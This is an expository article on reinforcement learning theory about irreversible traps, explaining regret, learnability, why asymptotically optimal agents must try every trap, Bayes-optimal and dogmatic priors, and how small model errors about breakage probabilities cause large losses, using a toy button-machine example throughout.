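# Avoiding irreversible traps when an agent's model of its environment is slightly wrong

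## Agents, environments, regret and traps

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward, and then the state changes. The agent can recover from most mistakes, but not from entering a trap, which is a state that causes a permanent loss of long-run value whatever the agent does afterwards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that no amount of good driving makes up for a crash. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give the example of an agent that goes down a steep slope and cannot climb back.

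An agent that knew exactly where the traps were could avoid them. Real agents work from a model that somebody guessed or they learned from limited data, and an almost correct model can still lead them to take a single fatal action. The proposed remedies mostly limit what the agent tries on its own. It may explore outward from actions already known to be safe, defer to a trusted advisor when in doubt, plan for the worst model consistent with its observations, or ask for help when a state looks unfamiliar. Explaining what these methods achieve requires a few definitions, nearly all of which one toy example can illustrate.

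### A machine with two states

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards, which here lie between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that how the agent reached a state makes no difference to what happens next.

Suppose a machine with three buttons is either working or broken. While it is working, pressing *Run* gives a reward of 1 and leaves it working, *Rest* gives 0 and leaves it working, and *Force* gives 1 and breaks it permanently. Once it is broken, every button gives 0 and changes nothing, so the broken state is a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses the same example, apart from the rest button.

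A policy is a rule for choosing actions, given the current state or, more generally, everything the agent has seen so far. To compare policies one has to add up rewards over an endless future, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite: a reward *n* steps ahead counts for γⁿ of its face value. The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about, so γ = 0.99 means about 100 steps and γ = 0.9999 about 10,000. Since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to exactly 1/(1 − γ), multiplying the sum by (1 − γ) brings it back to between 0 and 1. The result is the normalized value:

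$$V = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n} r_{n}\right]$$

Pressing run for ever has normalized value 1, and a broken machine has value 0.

Regret is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the agent. Suppose one agent presses rest for 100 steps and then settles on run, while another presses run 99 times and force on the hundredth step, after which it earns nothing. With a horizon of 100, the first agent's normalized regret is 1 − γ¹⁰⁰, about 0.63, and the second's is γ¹⁰⁰, about 0.37. With a horizon of 10,000, the figures are 0.01 and 0.99. The first agent's mistake matters less as the horizon grows, while the second agent loses nearly all the available reward. Without discounting, over *T* steps, the first loses 100 and the second loses *T* − 100. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to the time available,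 as the second agent's does.

Theorists call a set of environments learnable when a single algorithm's normalized regret goes to zero in all of them as the horizon grows. The algorithm must achieve this without knowing in advance which of the environments it is in. If it knew, it could follow the best policy for that environment, which has no regret by definition.

### Not knowing which machine it is

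Suppose the labels on run and force have worn off, leaving a red button and a blue one. The agent now has two hypotheses, or candidate models of its environment. In one, red breaks the machine, and in the other, blue does. Its prior is the weight it gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, say one half. Its posterior is the weight it gives each afterwards. Under Bayes's rule, the agent multiplies each prior weight by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If a warning light flickers on 80% of steps when red is the dangerous button and on 20% when blue is, then one flicker while the agent rests raises the weight on "red breaks it" from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. To gather this evidence, the agent gives up only the reward it could have earned by not resting. Without it, the agent can find out which button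 is dangerous only by pressing one, which may permanently break the machine.

Under Bayes's rule, a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. Most theorems therefore assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) assumes this for a countable class of hypotheses, which may be as large as all computable environments. Kosoy assumes it for a finite list and starts from equal weights. If the real machine breaks when someone presses either coloured button on a hot day, both of the agent's hypotheses are false, but it may still become very sure of one of them. More data does not necessarily correct a model that is slightly wrong in this way, and the error can lead the agent into a trap.

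### When an action is safe

"Permanent loss of long-run value" needs a sharper test than intuition, and Kosoy supplies one. Write V(s, γ) for the highest normalized value attainable from state *s*. The value of taking action *a* there, and acting as well as possible from then on, is

$$Q(s,a,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',\gamma)\big]$$

where *R* is the immediate reward and *s′* the next state. Now let γ approach 1, so that the agent becomes ever more patient. In a finite MDP both quantities settle to a limit. An action is safe when its limiting *Q* equals the limiting *V* of the state, or in other words when taking it keeps the highest attainable long-run value within reach. (Kosoy lets rewards depend on the state alone, but one can convert between the two forms by redefining the states.)

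For the working machine the sums are short:

| Button | Value at γ = 0.99 | Limit as γ → 1 | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Rest | 0.99 | 1 | yes |
| Force | 0.01 | 0 | no |

Resting counts as safe because losing one step doesn't matter to an infinitely patient agent. But an agent that rests forever takes a safe action at every step and earns nothing. Kosoy therefore also uses a narrower set, the Blackwell optimal actions, which are the best ones for every γ close enough to 1. For the working machine, the only such action is to run.

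The criterion also makes no allowance for small risks. If force broke the machine only one time in a thousand, the limiting value of force would be 0.999, which is less than 1, so force would still be unsafe. This is harsh but mathematically sound, since an agent that keeps using force will almost surely break the machine eventually.

The criterion can also be too lenient. Suppose the machine wears out and fails with probability 0.001 at every step, whatever the agent does. Then no policy keeps it working for ever, every limiting value is 0, and the criterion flags no button, not even force. But at γ = 0.99, running this machine has a value of about 0.91, and forcing it has a value of about 0.01. The criterion detects only losses of value that could otherwise have lasted for ever, so hardware that will fail anyway and tasks with deadlines need a finite-horizon version.

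In the broken state all the buttons have value 0, so the agent loses nothing by pressing any of them, and all of them are safe.

### Three ways of setting traps aside

Much of learning theory makes assumptions that rule out this problem. Plaut and colleagues say that nearly all of the theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. They identify three forms of the assumption.

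In episodic learning, the agent is reset to a starting state every *H* steps. If it breaks a machine in the third step, it loses the rest of that episode, but the machine is mended at the start of the next. No mistake loses more than *H* steps of reward, so the agent can try everything. Theorists understand this setting well. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long survey of the field, reports that with *S* states, *A* actions and *T* total steps, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order √(HSAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Assuming resets is reasonable for a board game or a good simulator. Kosoy's counterexamples are a spacecraft and a surgical operation, in cases where no simulation captures enough of the physical world to train in.

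**Reachability.** The second form drops the resets and assumes that the environment itself lets the agent return. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. It is weakly communicating if this holds apart from some states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. In such environments, as Yu and Heidt put it, the agent can always undo a mistake. The diameter *D* is the longest expected travel time from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. It is infinite in the broken machine example. No algorithm can guarantee a worst-case regret below the order of √(DSAT), which is the same expression as before with the diameter in place of the episode length. Both numbers measure how long the effects of one mistake can last.

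This assumption can hide a state that is a trap in practice. Suppose the broken machine has a 0.001 chance of working again at each step. It is now a communicating MDP with a diameter of 1,000 steps, so formally it contains no trap. But the broken state is worth only about 0.09 to an agent with a horizon of 100, compared with about 0.91 to an agent with a horizon of 10,000. A theorem for communicating MDPs covers this machine, but offers little reassurance when the agent's horizon is much shorter than the expected repair time.

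Guarantees without resets depend heavily on this assumption. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) write in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that, without resets, sublinear regret against the best long-run average requires some structural assumption of this kind. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026) tabulates earlier results for the harder case in which an adversary picks the losses. Every reset-free result in the table assumes that the MDP is either communicating or ergodic, a stronger condition under which every policy reaches every state. The table lists no reset-free results for unknown transition probabilities. Yu and Heidt hold that essentially no real system with irrevocable decisions is weakly communicating.

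**Counting from where the agent already is.** The third form looks least like an assumption, because it sits in the definition of regret. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proposed a measure they call γ-regret. In the notation used here it is

$$\text{Regret}_\gamma(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(V(s_t,\gamma) - r_t\big)$$

where *s_t* is the state that the agent is actually in at step *t* and *r_t* the reward it then receives. The benchmark is the best that anyone could do from that state. How the agent got there does not enter.

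Suppose the agent presses force on its first step. The machine is still working, so the benchmark is 1 and the agent receives 1. From then on both are 0, because no agent can earn reward from a broken machine. The agent's γ-regret is therefore zero at every step. An agent that rests once and then runs the machine perfectly forever has a γ-regret of 1, so by this measure it does worse than the agent that broke the machine.

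Another common version, which *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) uses, adds up at each visited state the gap between the best attainable discounted value and the value of the agent's own policy from that point, without normalizing. This does register the mistake at the moment the agent makes it, but it charges about one horizon's worth of reward and then nothing more. Over a million steps with γ = 0.99, the measures compare as follows:

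| Measure | Rest once, then run | Force on the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Regret from the beginning, undiscounted | 1 | 999,999 |
| γ-regret | 1 | 0 |
| Summed value gaps at visited states | 1 | 99 |

Only the first row grows with the number of steps, *T*. Dividing either of the other two by *T* gives an average regret for the wrecker that goes to zero as *T* increases, as a successful learner's should. Raising γ does not help, because the broken state has value 0 under every discount factor.

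Liu and Su designed their measure to judge learners with a limited time budget, not to excuse ruin. If a richer region lies *N* low-reward steps away and the agent has fewer than *N* steps left, it should stay put, and a comparison with the best infinite-run average would penalize it for doing so. The measure also permits sublinear bounds without any condition on the environment, as Zamir and colleagues note, and in weakly communicating environments they use it to control ordinary regret. Leike and colleagues prove a similar result. They call an environment recoverable if an agent that has behaved as badly as possible up to some late step can switch to the optimal policy and still get back most of the value. In a recoverable environment, and under mild conditions on the discounting, an agent that eventually does as well as possible from where it stands also has sublinear regret from the beginning.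 Without recoverability, as in the machine, an agent can meet the first standard and fail the second.

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter call an agent asymptotically optimal if its value, measured from its current history, converges to the best attainable from that history. They note that an agent that walked into an inescapable "hell" would still count as optimal, and they regard this as unavoidable for learning in environments that do not let the agent return.

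One repair is to keep the regret benchmark and also count resets. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) treats every bad absorbing state as one that triggers a reset, and requires the agent to keep both its regret and its number of resets low. The agent therefore can't do well by staying in a ruined state. This works where someone can reset the machine and where, at the start of every episode, some policy would avoid a reset.

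Without such a repair, these standards lead agents into traps as well as excusing them for falling in. Leike and colleagues observe that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because any of them might contain treasure. Kosoy similarly notes that algorithms that achieve low regret in the "given past errors" sense across sufficiently general environments end up entering every trap they encounter.

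## Why an agent cannot learn by trial where traps may exist

Suppose the earlier machine with worn-off labels has no warning light. Either red is run and blue is force, or the reverse. Rest still gives 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. Until the agent presses a coloured button, it observes the same things in both environments, so it must choose its actions with the same probabilities in both. Let *q* be the probability that the first coloured button it presses is red.

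If red is safe, the agent wrecks the machine with probability 1 − *q*, collecting a single reward of 1 on the way. If blue is safe, it wrecks the machine with probability *q*. Its normalized regret is therefore at least

$$\gamma(1-q)\ \text{ if red is safe},\qquad \gamma q\ \text{ if blue is safe}$$

The two regrets add up to γ, so the larger is at least γ/2. That is 0.495 for a horizon of 100 steps and 0.49995 for a horizon of 10,000, so a longer horizon doesn't help. Resting first doesn't help either, since the agent learns nothing from it, and an agent that rests forever has regret 1 in both environments. No algorithm's regret goes to zero in both, so the pair is not learnable. Kosoy uses essentially this pair to show that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one environment.

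The argument holds regardless of the agent's memory, computing power or ingenuity. Worst-case regret rises with more buttons. With ten coloured buttons, only one of them safe, the same calculation gives about 0.9.

An agent that has to survive many such choices does even worse. If it faces ten unrelated machines and has at best a 50% chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving all ten is at best about one in a thousand. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this repeated case in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They define the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of the chances in each round, and prove that, in general, any algorithm either consults its advisor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

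### Optimism and random exploration

Many learning algorithms explore by acting as though the most favorable model still consistent with the evidence were true, a rule theorists call optimism in the face of uncertainty. This rule works well when every mistake is recoverable. If the model was too optimistic, the agent gets less reward than it expected, corrects the model and continues.

Suppose the machine has a green button that gives 0.8 at every step and an unmarked button that either gives 1 forever or breaks the machine. An optimistic agent presses the unmarked button as long as it considers the good case plausible, even if the probability is only one in a hundred. At that probability, it gives up a certain normalized value of 0.8 for an expected value of about 0.01. If the machine breaks, the agent learns that its model was wrong but can no longer use that knowledge.

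Random exploration leads to the same result more slowly. If an agent running the original machine, with its run, rest and force buttons, picks a button at random on 3% of its steps, it presses force on 1% of steps. The machine then has a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps and almost no chance of lasting 1,000. The usual refinement is to explore less over time, for instance with probability 1/*t* at step *t*. This gives the machine about a 7% chance of lasting 1,000 steps and less than a 1% chance of lasting a million, and the chance still goes to zero. With probability 1/*t*², the machine lasts forever about 54% of the time, but only because the agent makes fewer than two random choices on average, which is hardly enough to learn anything.

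### Agents that have to try everything

The conflict between learning and surviving also affects agents that explore in less crude ways than acting at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer could calculate). Although asymptotic optimality ignores past mistakes, they prove that in a world where destruction remains possible, such an agent is destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

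The proof rests on the Try Everything Lemma. Suppose a recognizable situation keeps coming up, and the agent has a short plan it could try there, such as overloading the machine for one minute. It tries the plan in that situation 20 times and then never again. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the 21st attempt, then give the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Since the agent never makes that attempt, it observes the same things and acts the same way in both environments. In the second, it never gets the maximum reward that one more attempt would bring, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. The second environment is computable, so it is one of those in which an asymptotically optimal agent must succeed.

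An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore keep repeating every plan forever. If overloading the machine destroys the agent one time in a hundred, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

The lemma assumes that the agent's true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way of getting close to the maximum reward for ever, because an agent already in heaven would have nothing better to look for. The three agents of this kind that Cohen and colleagues review try everything whether or not this assumption holds. One is the Thompson sampling agent that Leike and colleagues analysed, which repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. Another is BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to gain enough information. As Leike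 and Hutter (2015) observe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

"Incapacitated" is a slightly loaded word for the theorem's result, which is that any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Inaccessible means that after some point the agent has no recurring, recognizable opportunity to bring the event about with more than some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that for something as capable as a person or an autopilot, losing every means of self-destruction implies a huge loss of ability. That seems right for a person. But an engineer who removes the force button also makes the breakdown inaccessible, and this improves the machine. So the result allows for an environment in which the traps have been blocked off, though somebody other than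 the exploring agent has to know what to block.

They also describe how one of them wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he would never know and might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

A guarantee about an agent's behavior in the limit is also weak because it doesn't cover any particular early step. Michael Cohen's *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* considers an agent that correctly learns what people value from its observations. Some finite sequence of observations would convince it that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny but positive probability that they write exactly that sequence. So no one can prove that the agent is safe with probability 1 over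 its whole lifetime. It is presumably safe in the long run, because random flips are too rare to keep misleading a competent learner.

Cohen says he is willing to take the cosmic-ray risk, and asks what stronger guarantee designers could aim for. One reply gives the obvious answer, a bound that holds with high probability by a stated time. Cohen's argument rules out a failure probability of exactly zero, but not one of 10⁻²⁰. For the two-button machine, however, the unavoidable failure probability is one half.

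### What Bayes-optimality still offers

An agent that should not try everything needs a way to decide what to leave untried. The standard approach is for it to maximize expected value under its prior, which makes it Bayes-optimal. Given a choice between the green button, worth 0.8, and the unmarked one, a patient Bayes-optimal agent presses the unmarked one only if it assigns the good case a probability above 0.8. It also accounts for the value of information correctly, so it will give up some reward for a safe test when the result could change its decision enough to make up for the loss.

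Cohen and colleagues give a worked example of such an agent giving up on exploration. One action always yields 0.5. The other yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent gives a weight of one half to the hypothesis that this step never comes. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action straight away raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it is worth trying. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the weight on that hypothesis becomes 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action. The agent then never tries the second action again, even if the better reward begins at step 150. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, which is a good thing in a dangerous world.

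Bayes-optimality doesn't guarantee low regret in any particular environment. If the agent's prior gives 0.9 to "red breaks it", the agent presses blue, and its regret averaged over the prior is about 0.1. But in the environment where blue is the fatal button, its regret is nearly 1 every time. The agent's performance depends on its prior, which may be bad in a way that experience never corrects.

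Leike and Hutter show that the wrong prior can keep even a Bayes-optimal agent from exploring. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal for a "universal" prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment. They take any computable policy and a small number ε, and construct a hypothesis under which the world behaves just as the agent's original mixture of hypotheses predicts, except that the first departure from the policy sends the agent to hell, where its reward is 0 forever. The new prior gives this hypothesis a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the original mixture ε/(1 + ε), and it is still universal. Departing from the policy is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the agent follows the policy for as long as it expects to earn more than ε by doing so.

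With ε = 0.1, an agent whose habit is pressing a button worth 0.2 presses that button indefinitely, even if the one next to it is worth 1. It never learns otherwise, because while it keeps to its habit, the hell hypothesis and the original mixture predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. Leike and Hutter call a prior that has this effect dogmatic. They mention two exceptions. The threat of hell can't deter an agent that looks only one step ahead, and in ergodic MDPs, which contain no hell, a Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon keeps growing becomes asymptotically optimal.

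Dogmatic priors are contrived, but the same thing happens on a small scale whenever an agent overrates a danger it never tests. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual remedy, which is to add an exploration component such as Thompson sampling. In an environment with traps, an agent with this component again has to try everything, including the traps.

### Traps that an agent can learn about safely

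In the two-button machine, the agent cannot learn which button is fatal because no safe action reveals which of the two environments it is in. Suppose the machine also has a lamp that the agent can safely switch on and that glows the color of the fatal button. The agent can use one step to switch on the lamp and then press the safe button forever. Its normalized regret is 1 − γ in both environments, which goes to zero as the horizon grows. The pair of environments is now learnable, even though the traps are unchanged.

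The lamp doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it shows the right colour 80% of the time, independently at each look, and the agent goes by the majority after *n* looks. By a standard bound on such votes, the majority is wrong with probability at most 0.8ⁿ, and the looks add about *n*(1 − γ) to the regret. With a horizon of 10,000 steps and 42 looks, total regret is about 0.0043. The number of looks needed grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, so regret still goes to zero.

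The lamp must be harmless, and the agent must know this in advance. If the agent also has to consider an environment in which switching on the lamp breaks the machine, it faces the same problem as before. Knowing beforehand that something informative is safe makes learning possible, and most of the remedies differ mainly in where that knowledge comes from. In exploring outward, the agent starts from a set of actions known to be safe and uses what it learns from them to certify others. In delegation, the advisor's choices are the safe source of information.

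Kosoy has claimed that checking whether a set of environments has enough lamps is NP-hard, and that computing a Bayes-optimal policy is also NP-hard when there are traps, even for small environments and few hypotheses. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A short construction supports both claims.

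Suppose a machine has a row of switches, which the agent sets up or down one at a time. Under each hypothesis, the machine starts as soon as the agent sets a switch to one of three positions, such as "switch 2 up, switch 5 down, switch 9 up", and then gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the agent reaches the end of the row without a match, the machine breaks. It is easy to satisfy any single hypothesis by matching one of its positions, but suppose there are a hundred hypotheses with equal weights. Until the machine starts, the agent's settings determine its history, so its policy amounts to one list of ups and downs. The long-run value of that policy is the fraction of hypotheses that the list satisfies.

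Finding the best list is MAX-3-SAT, which is NP-hard. The set of hypotheses is learnable exactly when some list satisfies all of them, and deciding whether one exists is 3-SAT, which is also NP-hard. Each hypothesis needs only two more states than there are switches. The difficulty comes from having a single attempt. If the machine reset itself after a failed row instead of breaking, the agent could satisfy the hypotheses one after another and would need at most a hundred rows.

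### Is the real world favourable?

The set of all computable environments is not learnable, because it includes both versions of the two-button machine. Yet people learn a great deal about a world that contains traps, and they usually survive. In 2018 Kosoy tentatively suggested that humanity avoids traps mainly because it happens to live in a fairly favourable environment. It is hard for one person or a small group to lead everyone into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate on trying something strange. On this view, human history is roughly like episodic learning in which each life is an episode, so others can learn from one person's fatal mistake.

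A critic replied that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by trial and error, and gave two examples. The first was chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Dealing with them took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could work out alone in a lifetime. The second was nuclear war, which people have to keep preventing by foresight because they cannot experiment with it.

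Kosoy replied that CFCs never gave a small group the power to destroy everyone, and that governments acted only once some damage was visible. That makes CFCs a poor test case for dangers that people must handle correctly the first time. This reply seems fair, but it also implies that the CFC case reveals little about irreversible harm. Kosoy also pointed out that in billions of years evolution has never produced an organism that wiped out all life, which suggests that doing so is difficult. The critic was not reassured, since most species have gone extinct and evolution would continue even if 99% of people died.

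Kosoy proposed a refined version of the conjecture to address nuclear war. The world may come in layers, so that what an agent learns safely in one layer is enough to warn it of the traps in the next. People know from earlier layers that nuclear war would be a disaster, so they needn't start one to find out. The critic objected that an agent might still give a 5% weight to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would do good on balance, perhaps by eliminating other destructive technologies for a long time. An agent that acts on hypotheses drawn from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling, would then start a war with 5% probability in every learning period. Kosoy expected that a sensible agent would discard the hypothesis first. The algorithm in Kosoy's later paper discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold, and it delegates any action it can't confirm as safe to an advisor. But the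 threshold sometimes eliminates the true hypothesis too, and the advisor must already know how to avoid the traps.

The critic and Kosoy disagree about what to require of an agent. The critic would give up on learnability and build an agent that maximizes expected value under a fixed, carefully chosen prior, accepting that it will do badly in some possible worlds. Kosoy objected that agents with simple priors tend towards paranoia. An agent that finds it plausible that raising its left arm leads to hell will never raise it, and so will never learn otherwise, as with the dogmatic prior. The scientists who first experimented with electricity and chemical reactions did not know enough physics to rule out destroying the world, and they had few other ways to proceed. On this view, being rational includes some optimism, which has worked well so far.

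Humanity's record of surviving its experiments is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to consult it if one of them had killed everyone. One reply to *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* makes the more modest claim that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences. That is probably true, and it would justify trying most things, but it doesn't help an agent recognize the exceptions, and a single exception is enough to ruin the agent.

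## How a small error in the model leads into a trap

Every algorithm failed on the two-button machine because the agent did not know which button was fatal. Most agents know more than that, but an agent whose model is nearly right can still lose almost everything. Suppose the machine again has the harmless green button, worth 0.8 at every step, and a run button, which gives 1 but breaks the machine for good with probability *p* at each press. The agent's model is correct except that it sets *p* to 0, so the agent presses run.

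### What the machine is really worth

Let *V* be the normalized value of pressing run at every step. The agent receives 1 now, which counts for 1 − γ after normalization. With probability 1 − *p* the machine still works and the future is worth *V* again, and with probability *p* the future is worth 0. So

$$V = (1-\gamma) + \gamma(1-p)V, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}$$

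With *p* = 0 this value is 1, as in the agent's model. With *p* = 0.001 it is 0.91 at γ = 0.99 and 0.09 at γ = 0.9999, so the same error makes the agent's value 9% lower than it expects in the first case and 91% lower in the second.

If *H* is the horizon, the formula becomes 1/(1 + γ*pH*). The product *pH* is roughly the number of times the machine would break within one horizon if someone repaired it each time. When *pH* is much less than 1, the error hardly matters. When it is about 1, the agent loses about half the value, and when it is much more than 1, the agent loses nearly all of it. So a model is only "slightly" wrong about a trap if the error is much smaller than 1/*H*.

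Run beats green as long as *V* is above 0.8, which means *p* must be below 0.25/(*H* − 1). For a horizon of 100 the threshold is about 0.0025, so at *p* = 0.001 the agent chooses correctly despite its wrong model. For a horizon of 10,000 the threshold is 0.000025, and with the same *p* the agent gets 0.09 instead of the 0.8 it could have had from green.

### Two limits that give different answers

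The table gives the value of always pressing run for several breakage probabilities and discount factors.

| *p* | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every column climbs to 1 as *p* shrinks. Every row except the last falls to 0 as γ approaches 1. In symbols,

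$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\,\lim_{p\to0} V = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \lim_{p\to0}\,\lim_{\gamma\to1} V = 0$$

In Kosoy's test for a safe action, γ goes to 1 while *p* stays fixed, so run fails the test for any positive *p*, however small. At *p* = 0, run is safe and is the only Blackwell optimal action. A very patient agent should therefore always choose run when *p* is zero and never when *p* is positive.

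The jump also affects what theorists can prove. Kosoy's regret theorem requires γ to be high enough that the Blackwell optimal actions are the best ones under every hypothesis. On this machine, the horizon must be longer than 1 + 0.25/*p*, which is 251 steps if *p* is one in a thousand and about 250,000 steps if it is one in a million. Adding a hypothesis with a tiny but positive breakage probability therefore means the theorem applies only at horizons far longer than most practical ones.

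Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton (2020), in *Occupation measures arising in finite stochastic games*, worked out what happens between the two limits. They study games whose players become ever more patient, and they let the transition probabilities shrink along with the discount rate λ = 1 − γ. Suppose the chance of permanently leaving a state shrinks like *c*λ^*e*. On the time scale that matters to the players, about 1/λ steps, the process stays in the state if *e* is greater than 1 and leaves almost at once if *e* is less than 1. If *e* equals 1, it is still there after *t* horizons of 1/λ steps with probability exp(−*ct*). For the machine, this last case gives a value of 1/(1 + *c*), which is the 0.50 on the diagonal of the table, where *c* = 1.

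Mathematicians call a perturbation singular if an arbitrarily small error can have a large effect, and regular if the effect fades away along with the error. Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv point out in *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes* that most of the theory treats transition probabilities as known exactly, although most applications use estimates. Their example of a singular perturbation, which they credit to Schweitzer, has two states, and the process switches between them with probability ε/2 at each step. If ε is 0, the process stays forever where it started, but for any positive ε, however small, it spends half its time in each state in the long run.

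The difference comes from the recurrent classes, which are groups of states that a process can never leave once inside and keeps revisiting. When *p* = 0, "working" is a recurrent class by itself, but for any positive *p* the only recurrent class is "broken". A perturbation that leaves these classes unchanged is called regular.

A small error is therefore less worrying in two situations. The first is when the discount factor is fixed. The perturbation is then regular, and a policy that is best in the model stays nearly best if the error is small enough, although by the formula for *V* the error must be very small at long horizons. The second is when the agent can get from any state to any other in the model. If every error is smaller than the model's smallest positive transition probability, every route in the model also exists in the real environment, which therefore has no traps. But if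 the model includes a slow and unlikely way back from a bad state, the errors must be smaller still.

Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016), in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*, show that raising γ towards 1 is a singular perturbation of the optimization problem that defines the best policy. They build on an older expansion of the normalized value as *g* + (1 − γ)*h* + …, where *g* is the long-run average reward and *h*, the bias, reflects what happens before the process settles down. For run with *p* = 0.001, *g* is 0 and *h* is 1,000, the number of rewards the agent expects before the machine breaks. At γ = 0.9999 the two terms give 0.1, close to the true 0.09. At γ = 0.99 they give 10, although the normalized value cannot exceed 1. The long-run analysis therefore describes this machine only if the agent's horizon is well over 1/*p*, and for much shorter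 horizons the model with *p* = 0 is the better guide.

### The simulation lemma

The machine is one example, and a general theorem called the simulation lemma bounds the damage for any environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration. Suppose the model and the environment have the same states, actions and rewards, and that for every state and action the model puts at most a share ε of the next-state probability in the wrong place. Then for any fixed policy

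$$\left|V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{real}}\right| \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound comes from adding up the model's errors as the policy runs in the real environment. At each step, the model assigns at most ε of the probability to the wrong next states. Landing in the wrong state can change the normalized future value by at most 1, so each step adds at most γε to the error before discounting. An error made *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, so the total is at most γε(1 + γ + γ² + …).

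For the machine, ε equals *p*. With *p* = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.099 and the true error is 0.090, so the bound is nearly exact. With γ = 0.9999, the bound is 10. Two normalized values cannot differ by more than 1, so the lemma gives no information at this horizon.

The bound fails because it counts the same probability again and again. It adds a fresh ε of misplaced probability at every step, so after 10,000 steps it has misplaced ten times as much as there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps. After *t* steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^*t*, which shrinks towards 0 and never goes below it. With equal rewards, and in normalized terms, their bound is

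$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon}$$

This bound equals 1 − *V* for the machine, which is 0.91 at γ = 0.9999. The two match because Lobel and Parr prove that the bound can't be improved by using a pair of two-state environments, one in which the good state lasts forever and one in which it leaks into a worthless state with probability ε. For a given amount of misplaced probability, the worst error a model can make is therefore to miss a small chance of falling into a trap. They also describe ε as a change in the discount factor. A run button with *p* = 0.001 lowers γ from 0.9999 to about 0.9989, which shortens the agent's effective horizon from 10,000 steps to about 909.

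The older lemma is the best linear approximation to this bound near ε = 0. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites this tightness to argue that further gains must come from changing the objective used to fit the model, since a sharper analysis of the gap could add little.

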